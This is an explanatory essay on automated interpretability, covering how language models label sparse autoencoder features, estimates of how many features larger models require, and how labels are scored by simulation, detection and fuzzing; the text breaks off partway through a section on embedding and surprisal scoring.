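# Can stronger language models label features as fast as larger models require?

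## How language models came to label the parts of other models

Automated interpretability means using one language model to describe, in plain words, what the internal parts of another respond to. A description is usually a short phrase, such as "days of the week", and researchers call it an explanation, an interpretation or a label. The practice took its present form in May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023).

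The work belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model as well as what comes out of it. Researchers look inside because a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception, according to OpenAI's summary page for the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used to look for these problems by examining neurons one at a time, which is not feasible in a network with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

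The method has three roles, and one model may fill two of them. The subject model is the one under study. The explainer writes the labels. The scorer tests a label by using it to predict where the labelled part is active.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. A neuron is one built-in position in such a list, and it is active on a token when its number is high. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and reads the passages on which the neuron is most active, called its activating examples.

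The passages that activate a neuron often have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small single-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Even a skilled writer couldn't describe it well in a short phrase.

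The usual explanation is superposition. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap but seldom interfere with each other, because any one passage involves only a few of the concepts. The drawback is that a single neuron takes part in many combinations.

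Bricken and colleagues also found that individual neurons still mixed topics in models trained with activations so sparse that superposition could not occur. A toy case shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron that can only be on or off, and it reads four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on for one kind only, the model predicts that kind perfectly and must guess among three tokens for the rest, at an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Since training lowers the loss, it produces the neuron that is on for two kinds.

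A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the subject model's activations after the subject model is finished. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each pair of f and d in the sum is a feature. The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, which stays the same for every token, and fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation on the current token; b is a constant offset. The SAE's encoder computes the activations from x, setting any negative value to zero, and its decoder computes the sum. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE to minimize both the squared difference between x and the rebuilt vector and a penalty proportional to the total of the feature activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so the SAE has to rebuild each vector from a few features. The hope is that each feature then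 stands for one thing.

The researcher chooses the number of features, n, which is the dictionary width. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 most closely. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, label features and neurons and then predict activations from the labels. It did significantly better on features. Claude also judged from the labels which next tokens each feature or neuron makes more likely, and it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

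Dictionaries soon grew, and in 2024 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). Only a tiny share of a dictionary is active on any one token. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues examined (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024), fewer than 60 features were active per token. But an SAE doesn't name its features, so a person or a model has to read the examples that activate each one and say what they share. Paulo and colleagues consider this infeasible for people when there are millions of features.

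### The explain-and-score loop

The procedure for labeling features predates these dictionaries by a few months, and OpenAI first ran it on neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the design in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that most activated a given neuron. GPT-4, the explainer, received those texts as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one, and wrote a short label. One such label, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

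GPT-4 then acted as the scorer. It received the label and a text, without the neuron's real activations, and predicted an activation for every token. If the predicted and real activations rise and fall together, the label has captured something about the neuron. Researchers call the correlation between them the simulation score, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a useless label. A scorer that predicts token by token is also called a simulator.

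Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample of test texts may contain almost no activity to predict. The researchers therefore also scored labels on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that this mixture was ten texts for each neuron in the released data, five of each sort. The researchers also worried that a label might help GPT-4 predict activations through an association no human reader would see. They asked people to compare labels, and people preferred those with higher scores, according to Atkinson and Feucht.

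OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The vast majority scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, which means that, by GPT-4's estimate, the label accounts for most of what the neuron does when it is most active. Huang and colleagues put the figure at about 1,700, or 0.6%. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces one of the successes, a neuron in the fifth layer that is active on citations. OpenAI conceded that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people.

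A neuron may score low because the explainer missed a pattern or because the neuron is so polysemantic that no short label could fit. One of the 2023 experiments helps distinguish these causes. The researchers searched the tenth layer for directions, meaning combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search adjusted each direction to raise its score, which partly explains the high average. Even so, GPT-4 could evidently describe some directions in that layer well, though not most of the neurons.

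SAEs fill that gap. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that SAE features scored far higher on the same kind of test than directions from other methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

The loop is still in use on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, whose *oai_token-act-pair* page shows OpenAI's original prompt applied to SAE features with newer explainers. In the version by Paulo and colleagues, the explainer reads 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, and the scorer has the easier task of sorting passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a similar classification test on a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. The mean accuracy over 100 of its neurons was 0.866, where guessing gives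 0.5. The paper reports that this is 43% higher than for an ordinary model of equal loss, which implies about 0.61 for the ordinary model's neurons. This result is better for sparse models than Bricken and colleagues' experience would predict, but it also suggests that ordinary neurons are still about as hard to label as they were in 2023.

### One feature through the loop

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The example goes back to the 2023 project by Bills and colleagues. According to the project's author notes, Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that GPT-4's labels were too broad.

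The loop begins by collecting passages that activate the feature, in which "stop" follows "won't" or "don't". The explainer sees "stop" marked as the active word in every passage, so it may well label the feature "the word 'stop'". This label is too broad. It covers every case in which the feature is active, but also many in which it is not, such as "bus stop". An explainer that happens to see mostly passages with "don't" may instead write "'stop' after 'don't'". That label is too narrow, because it is always right about the passages it picks out but misses those with "won't".

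Two standard measures, precision and recall, capture the difference. Precision is the share of places picked out by the label in which the feature is active. Recall is the share of the feature's active places that the label picks out. Suppose a body of text contains "stop" 1,000 times, of which 60 follow "don't" and 40 follow "won't".

| Label | Places picked out | Of these, active | Precision | Recall |
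|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

On these numbers, the broad label is wrong nine times out of ten, but this will barely lower its simulation score. In the strongly activating texts, "stop" nearly always appears in the right setting, so a scorer given the broad label predicts activity in the right place. It would make mistakes only on texts that mention something like a bus stop or a full stop, and five random texts will seldom include one. The narrow label scores lower because some of the strongly activating texts say "won't stop" and the scorer misses them. EleutherAI therefore describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall.

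Gao and colleagues add that as dictionaries grow, their features become rarer and more specific, and overly broad labels become a more serious problem, which matters for larger models. For example, the label "stop" fits a feature that responds to any "stop", but it is too broad for one that responds only to "stop" after two particular words.

### The argument that labelling will keep up

OpenAI presented the 2023 work as part of a plan to automate alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It said one attraction of the method was that it "scales with the pace of AI development", because models will produce better explanations as they become better assistants. This improvement can keep pace with ever larger subject models only if three premises hold.

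1. Cost: the cost per label falls at least as fast as the number of features needing labels grows.
2. Quality: stronger explainers write better labels.
3. Checking: researchers can check the labels at that scale.

The cost of labeling a dictionary is the number of features times the cost per label, so if the number of features grows fifty-fold, the total stays the same only if each label costs a fiftieth as much. Gao and colleagues extracted 16 million features from GPT-4, roughly fifty times the number of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

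The cheapest labels and the best ones tend to come from different explainers. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open model, and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose interpretations were somewhat better. A laboratory that keeps using a weak explainer as its price drops can satisfy the cost premise without benefiting from the quality premise.

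The premise that stronger explainers write better labels is about explainers labeling the same features, but a larger subject model has different features. In 2023, OpenAI found that labels scored higher when the explainer was more capable, but that the method worked poorly on larger subject models. If both remain true, explainers could improve while the labels for the newest subject model get no better.

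Checking labels can cost more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features of a small Llama model, with $5 spent on writing the labels and $45 on scoring them. The ratio depends on how many passages the scorer has to read, but this example shows how the cost premise can hold for writing labels even when checking them takes most of the budget. Checks for precision cost the most. Gao and colleagues call them "extremely expensive" when GPT-4 does the predicting, and they instead used a cheaper method that describes features as patterns of words.

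A scoring method can be practical at scale and still miss errors in the labels. OpenAI computed simulation scores for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues then took 300 of the labels that scored at least 0.8 and tested them on sentences written for the purpose and on text that activated the neurons. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. Among these 300, labels with higher simulation scores were no more accurate.

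Part of the trouble is that ordinary language is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that readers differ on whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, so two careful scorers could mark the same label differently. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) find that labels in general can be vague and inconsistent, and propose replacing free prose with a structured notation.

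The premise about checking matters most of the three, because the evidence for the quality premise consists largely of scores. If a score rewards broad labels, an explainer that writes "stop" for every feature of this kind will score higher than one that tries to state the exact condition and gets it slightly wrong.

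## How many features a larger model needs

The cost premise compares the price of a label with the number of features that need one. Researchers use "number of features" for three counts. The first is the dictionary width, which the researcher chooses. The second is the live count, which excludes features that are never active on the text the researcher tries. The third is the number of separate concepts that the subject model represents and uses. Papers usually give the width in the abstract and the share of live features further down. The argument about larger models depends on the third count, which nobody has measured for a language model.

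An SAE's width can be much larger than its number of live features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of three widths on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They called a feature dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The live counts below are calculated from the widths and shares of dead features they report.

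| Width | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the narrowest, but only about 11 times as many live features. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 was half as wide, with 16 million entries, but it had more live features, about 15 million, because only 7% of its entries were dead. Gao and colleagues credit two changes to the training. They set the encoder's starting weights to match the decoder's, and they added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of the features in their tests died.

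A dead feature needs no label, so the widest Claude dictionary needs about 12 million labels, not 34 million. Dead features are also becoming less common. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses the same extra loss term and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost every SAE. The width of a recent dictionary is therefore a fair guide to its number of live features, but a much poorer guide to the number of concepts.

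### Counting a full set

One SAE covers one place in the subject model. The size of a full set is therefore:

features = layers × places read in each layer × width

Researchers usually read activations from up to three places in a layer. One is the residual stream, the main activation vector, which each layer reads and adds to. The other two are the outputs of the layer's two components: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which works on each token separately and contains the neurons.

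*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) trained a full set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers. The wider dictionaries have 131,072 features each, so the residual stream alone has 32 × 131,072, or about 4.2 million. Adding the attention and MLP outputs brings the total to 12.6 million. The set also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but rebuild an MLP's output from its input, and a narrower version of every dictionary with 32,768 features. Altogether, 32 layers × 4 types × 2 widths gives 256 dictionaries and about 21 million features for one fairly small model.

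Google DeepMind has built two such collections for its open Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers Gemma 2, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3. The table below compares them with the others. For each model, it counts the widest dictionaries available at every layer, including one version of each and excluding transcoders. It counts only one layer for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, because the laboratories described only one, and three for Gemma 2 27B, because *Gemma Scope* covers only three. The layer counts for Gemma 3 are inferred from the layer that *Gemma Scope 2* lists as halfway through each model.

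| Subject model | Source | Layers × places | Width | Total features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | 1 × 1 | 33,554,432 | 33.6 million |
| GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues | 1 × 1 | 16 million | 16 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | He and colleagues | 32 × 3 | 131,072 | 12.6 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | Lieberum and colleagues | 42 × 3 | 131,072 | 16.5 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | Lieberum and colleagues | 3 × 1 | 131,072 | 0.4 million |
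| Gemma 3 270M | McDougall and colleagues | 18 × 3 | 262,144 | 14.2 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | McDougall and colleagues | 62 × 3 | 262,144 | 48.8 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | *Qwen-Scope* | 64 × 1 | 81,920 | 5.2 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | *Qwen-Scope* | 48 × 1 | 131,072 | 6.3 million |

Three of these models have 27 billion parameters, and their feature totals are 0.4, 5.2 and 48.8 million. The totals differ only because researchers made different choices about how many places to read in the model and how wide to make each dictionary. Gemma 3 27B has a hundred times as many parameters as Gemma 3 270M, but McDougall and colleagues used the same widths for both, so its total is larger only because it has more layers. The Qwen team instead used 16 features for every number in the activation vector. For its mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, it also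 released dictionaries four times as wide to capture finer detail.

The number of features also depends on the budget. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (one pebibyte is about a million gigabytes). They covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models but only three layers of the largest, which ended up with the fewest features.

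Since 2024 the open collections have grown by covering more layers and models, while the widest single dictionaries in the table are still the two from that year. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues this pattern by adding SAEs for the chat versions of the Qwen3 models and covering all three places in every layer, where *Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 as offering "full coverage at scale", meaning coverage of the whole model family, not of the concepts inside a model. Nobody has published a set that is both as wide as the GPT-4 dictionary and as complete as the Gemma ones. For a model with 100 layers, such a set would have 1.6 billion features in the residual stream alone.

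Some published totals count the same features more than once. Lieberum and colleagues report more than 30 million features across the roughly 400 SAEs in Gemma Scope, "though many features likely overlap". They released most of these SAEs in several versions that differ in how many features are active per token, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs. Someone who wants to describe a Gemma model would choose one version to label.

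### The case for very large counts

The most systematic evidence comes from the rebuilding error, the gap between the subject model's real activations and the SAE's version of them. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the results, with n for the width and k for the number of features active on each token:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

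They scaled the error so that a value of 1 is what one would get by predicting the average activation every time. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second does not contain n, so it is a floor that extra width cannot lower. With 32 active features per token, the formula gives these values:

| Width | Error |
|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.25 |
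| Unlimited | 0.20 |

Halving the part of the error that width can remove takes about 70 times as many features. Gao and colleagues also compared subject models of different sizes that share GPT-4's design. With k held at 32, a larger subject model needed a wider dictionary to reach the same error, and its error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is the most direct evidence that larger models require more features, but it doesn't establish how many they need in total.

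The existing dictionaries leave something out. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the version rebuilt from 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says that mapping a frontier model fully "may need to scale to billions or trillions of features", but does not show how it reached those numbers. The leftover error may not all come from missing features. Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor in their formula may come from other kinds of structure in the activations, or from noise, which no number of additional features would describe.

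The number of features needed also depends on how rare the concepts are. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts get their own features only in larger dictionaries. They estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. By this rule, the largest Claude dictionary, with about 12 million live features, would tend to miss concepts that occur less than once in 12 million tokens.

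The rule makes sense if concept frequencies follow the same pattern as word frequencies. In ordinary text, the thousandth most common word appears roughly a thousandth as often as the most common one. If an SAE's training assigns features to concepts in order of frequency, a dictionary of n features covers the n most common concepts, and the rarest of these has a frequency proportional to 1/n. Covering concepts that are ten times rarer then takes a dictionary ten times as wide. A larger subject model probably represents more rare concepts, such as minor historical figures or little-used software libraries, so this argument also predicts more features for larger models.

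Gao and colleagues found some evidence that the additional entries include recognizable concepts. They assembled 61 classification tasks for properties that a good dictionary should contain, such as a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally had better features for these tasks. Because the researchers chose the properties in advance, the result shows that width helps with familiar concepts but is little help in estimating how many unfamiliar ones remain.

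The most widely applicable estimate is from Paulo and colleagues, who expect that models such as Llama 3.1 70B and 405B "could easily reach hundreds of millions, if not billions," of features. They give no calculation, but we can check the estimate with the formula for a full set. The 405B model has 126 layers, and its activation vectors are four times as long as those of the 8B model. If dictionary width grows in proportion, each dictionary has 524,288 features, and dictionaries at three places in each layer give a total of about 198 million. The same method gives 63 million for the 70B model, which has 80 layers and vectors twice as long as the 8B model's. Reaching a billion for the 405B model would take about 2.6 million features per dictionary, which is more than in the open collections' dictionaries but far fewer than in those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The estimate is therefore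 a reasonable forecast of how many dictionary entries researchers might create, but it isn't evidence of how many concepts the models contain.

Training has to scale as well as labelling. According to Templeton and colleagues, the compute needed to train an SAE grows with the product of its width and the number of training steps. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grows roughly as the width to the power 0.65. Together, these figures imply that a billion-feature SAE would take about 900 times as much compute to train as the 16-million-feature one. The true figure could be higher, since Gao and colleagues point out that the number of training tokens cannot keep growing more slowly than the width forever, because each feature would eventually have almost no text to learn from. Better code would lower it. Labelling only has to keep pace with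 the SAEs that someone has enough compute to train, and their size grows more slowly than the number of features that larger models need in theory.

### Splitting, absorption and duplicates

None of the evidence from reconstruction error can show how many concepts there are, because an SAE can lower its error without finding anything new. In the extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry for each possible vector, but it would reveal no structure. They also point out that comparing errors across widths isn't quite fair, since a wider dictionary has more ways to encode the same vector.

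Real dictionaries show a milder form of this, called feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a narrow dictionary becomes several specific features in a wider one. In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, a 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-feature dictionary had three, which responded to different parts or kinds of base64 text.

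This happens because of the training objective. Suppose the subject model represents each day of the week as the sum of two vectors, c + s, where c is the same for all seven days and s differs for each. An SAE could handle the days in three ways.

| Features in the dictionary | Entries | Active per token | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| c only | 1 | 1 | the squared length of s |
| c, and a separate s for each day | 8 | 2 | 0 |
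| c + s for each day | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimize the squared error plus a fixed penalty for every active feature. Seven combined features achieve a lower loss than one general feature and seven specific ones, because they rebuild the vectors equally well with half as many active features. A narrow dictionary is too small to include all seven, so it learns a single "days of the week" feature instead. Widening the dictionary replaces that one label with seven, although the subject model has not changed.

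Whether the seven labels are redundant depends on what they are for. A reader who wants to know whether the model represents dates learns little from them, but someone investigating why the model treats Fridays differently needs the specific feature. Templeton et al. show both levels of detail in Claude 3 Sonnet: the 1-million-feature dictionary has a feature for popular tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge, and the 34-million-feature dictionary has one that responds most strongly to the bridge itself. He et al. view splitting more favourably, concluding from the geometry of their Llama features that it enables the discovery of new features. Splitting therefore increases the number of labels, but it gives no reason to think that the number of concepts has increased by the same amount.

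Feature absorption is a related fault. In the same example, suppose that the dictionary has room for "days of the week" and for just one specific day, Friday. Training loss is lowest when the Friday feature has the direction c + s. The general feature then does not activate on Fridays, because the Friday feature already includes its part of the vector. It still activates on the other six days, so "days of the week" looks like a good label but is wrong for one day in seven. Absorption adds few entries to a dictionary, but no single feature now marks every day of the week, so counting features, even live ones with sensible labels, would not give the number of concepts.

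SAEs may also merge independent concepts. McDougall and colleagues mention that this happens in toy models, because using one combined feature is sparser than using two separate ones. Merging could greatly increase the number of features. For example, ten colours and ten shapes need 20 features if the SAE keeps them separate, but 100 if it has one for each pair. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether SAEs also do this in language models, so we don't know how much of a large dictionary consists of such pairs.

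McDougall and colleagues cite findings that wider SAEs capture some features that narrower ones miss completely, which suggests that the additions are real, but also that high-level features split into finer ones, so parts of the old list disappear. If SAEs were uncovering one fixed list of units, a wider dictionary would keep everything in a narrower one and add some rarer entries. The choice of sparsity also changes the list, which is why Lieberum and colleagues released several versions at each width. No one has found a width at which a dictionary stops changing and could count as complete.

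Training methods can reduce the problem. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary has to rebuild the activations reasonably well without the rest. This rewards the SAE for keeping a general "days of the week" feature even when there is room for specific ones. They also leave open whether this resolves splitting. If it does, researchers could label the first part of each dictionary and label the rest only where they need more detail.

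Features are most clearly redundant between layers. The formula for a full set multiplies the width by the number of layers, as though every layer had its own concepts. Paulo and colleagues compared the labels of separately trained SAEs and found that SAEs on nearby layers of the residual stream are highly similar. This is expected, because each layer adds to the stream and leaves most of it in place. McDougall and colleagues found that simply joining SAEs from several layers produced many features for nearly the same concept, so whenever they chose a feature from an early layer, they excluded its closest matches in later layers.

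That procedure finds matches by taking the dot product of two vectors, which takes far less compute than asking a language model for a label. If a typical feature persisted through four layers, a laboratory could write one label and reuse it for the next three. How long features persist is unclear, and McDougall and colleagues list matching features across layers as an open problem. A feature's meaning might also change slightly from one layer to the next, until the old label no longer fits. Even so, the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B probably multiply its number of features by much more than its number of concepts.

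Chat versions of a model can similarly reduce the labeling work. Every dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 comes in two forms, one for the original model and one for the version trained to follow instructions. McDougall and colleagues made the second by adjusting the first, and they cite earlier work in which most features remained interpretable after such a change. Many of the labels should carry over, although someone would have to check a sample.

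### Dead features and rare ones

Whether a feature counts as live depends on the text that researchers run through the model. Paulo and colleagues examined the dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B, which have 131,072 features per layer. They used 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a collection of web text, cut into passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the features in a dictionary, or about 20,000, were never active and so were unusable. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the share fell to 5%. On the Pile, which is closer to the dictionaries' training text, it was 1%, or about 1,300 features, even with the short passages.

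Most of the silent features were therefore inactive because the sample lacked the kind of text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues also found that 30% of the features in these dictionaries were active no more than 200 times in the RedPajama sample, compared with about 10% in dictionaries of 16,000 features for the same model. They suggest that the wider dictionaries had learned more features specific to their training data. These features also need labels, but a laboratory that samples the wrong corpus will have no examples to show the explainer.

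The usual test for dead features uses too few tokens to detect very rare features. A concept that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size, and one that occurs once in a billion has a 99% chance. If someone trained the billion-feature dictionary that Templeton and colleagues' estimate calls for, a test on 10 million tokens would count many of its rarest features as dead even if all of them worked.

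Collecting examples for such features would be a large job in itself. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, finding the 40 examples that Paulo and colleagues show the explainer takes about 40 billion tokens, as much text as Gao and colleagues used to train the GPT-4 dictionary. One pass through the text can serve every feature in the dictionary, but lower prices for explainers would not reduce the amount of text to process.

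### Labels for part of a dictionary

Some uses of a dictionary need only a few labels. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answered an English prompt with some Chinese mixed in. The team ranked the features by how active they were on that answer, found a Chinese-language feature among the most active, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English only. *Qwen-Scope* also describes a contrastive method, which picks out the features whose average activations differ most between texts that have some property and texts that lack it. Both methods select features before anyone has labelled them.

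Far fewer features are involved in such cases. The sparser dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B allow at most 50 active features per token in each of 64 layers, so a full account of what the SAEs find on one token involves at most 3,200 of the 5.2 million features. Examining so few features works when there is already an output to investigate or a property to test for. A researcher looking for a capacity for deception that nobody has yet observed needs labels for the whole dictionary, including its rarest features, because the relevant features may not have been active on any text collected so far.

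## How a label is scored

A laboratory that labels a whole dictionary has to judge most of the labels by their scores. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that nearly all published scoring methods compare two lists. The first gives the feature's real activation on each token or passage in a test set, and the second gives how well the label fits it. In automated scoring, a language model produces the second list. The methods differ in what they show the model, which formula they use to compare the lists, and which errors they miss.

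### Simulation

Simulation is the oldest automated method and still the most common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list about ten studies that use it. From the label and the text, the scorer predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between real and predicted activations, over the tokens of all the test texts together:

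r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)² )

Here aₜ is the real activation on token t, pₜ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages over the whole test set. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out that r stays the same if the scorer doubles all its predictions or adds a constant to them, so the scorer doesn't need to predict the feature's scale, only which tokens activate it and how strongly relative to each other.

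For a feature that is either on or off, and rarely on, the formula gives roughly the square root of the product of precision and recall. A label that is too broad or too narrow therefore loses points on a representative sample of text. But researchers rarely use such a sample, because the feature would hardly ever be active in it.

Another objection, from Feldhus and Kopf, is that the score depends on a second model that nobody fully understands, so a high score may reflect that model's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the label.

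### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. An SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of passages, so predicting whether it is active matters more than predicting how strongly.

In detection, the scorer reads the label and five passages in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each, according to whether the passage fits the label. In fuzzing, the passages also have marks around some of their tokens, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits. A positive item is a passage that activates the feature (detection) or one with marks on the tokens that activate it (fuzzing). A negative item is an inactive passage or one with marks on the wrong tokens. Both methods use the same formula:

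balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive items accepted + share of negative items rejected)

Averaging the two shares matters when the groups differ in size. EleutherAI first ran detection with 50 active and 20 inactive passages per feature. A scorer that always answered 1 would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

The same label can score very differently on the two tests. One feature that Paulo and colleagues examined in Gemma 2 9B is mostly active on "is", in phrases such as "This is needed because". Its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. This was specific enough about the token to score 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could identify the marked word as a linking verb. But the label was too vague about the context, and it scored 0.43 on detection, which is worse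 than guessing. Without the marks, the scorer rejected passages that activated the feature and accepted others that did not, such as a sentence in which a neuroscientist calls some research a tour de force.

Another feature in the same layer had a label about web links that contain query parameters, the part of an address that passes data to a site. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer saw marks either on links or on ordinary words, which are easy to tell apart. In simulation, it had to predict which parts of a link would activate the feature, and the label didn't specify which. For example, if a feature is active on one token of each 20-token link and the scorer predicts activity on all 20, precision is 1/20 and the correlation is about 0.22. The label may still be good enough for a reader who only wants to know what kind of text activates the feature.

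The earlier example of a feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows which errors each test misses. Suppose the 1,000 occurrences of "stop" are in separate passages, in a corpus of 100,000 passages of 32 tokens each, and the scorer applies every label correctly.

| Label | Detection | Fuzzing | Correlation over all the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
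| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The label "stop" loses almost nothing on detection, because fewer than 1% of inactive passages contain the word. It loses nothing on fuzzing, because the wrong marks almost never fall on "stop". The narrow label loses much more on both tests, even though it is more accurate.

Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias on real neurons in vision and language models. They started with the correct concept for each neuron, then either deleted half of the items that had the concept or added random items until there were twice as many. A sound score should fall in either case. Balanced accuracy fell for 99% of neurons when they deleted items, but for only 54% when they added them, because false positives barely affect the score when a concept is rare. If a concept occurs in one passage in 10,000, doubling the number of passages marked as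 having it lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.00005. Pearson correlation passed both tests when computed on a fair sample.

Negative items that nearly fit a label make it easier to detect when the label is too broad. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking these items from features with similar decoder directions, and cite findings that a significant fraction of current labels can't distinguish a feature from its neighbours. EleutherAI also tried generation scoring, in which a model writes ten passages to fit the label and the score is the number that activate the feature. Most passages written for the label "stop" would probably fail to activate it. A label that is too narrow can still get a perfect score, because every passage written for "stop" after "don't" activates the feature. For many of the 300 labels in this experiment, the model wrote passages that did not activate the feature, though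 some of these failures may be due to the model rather than the label.

### Embedding and surprisal

In two methods that use less compute, the scorer gives each passage a number instead of a yes or no. The label's score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage has a higher number than a randomly chosen inactive one. For example, if three active passages have the numbers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and two inactive ones have 0.5 and 0.2, the active passage is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

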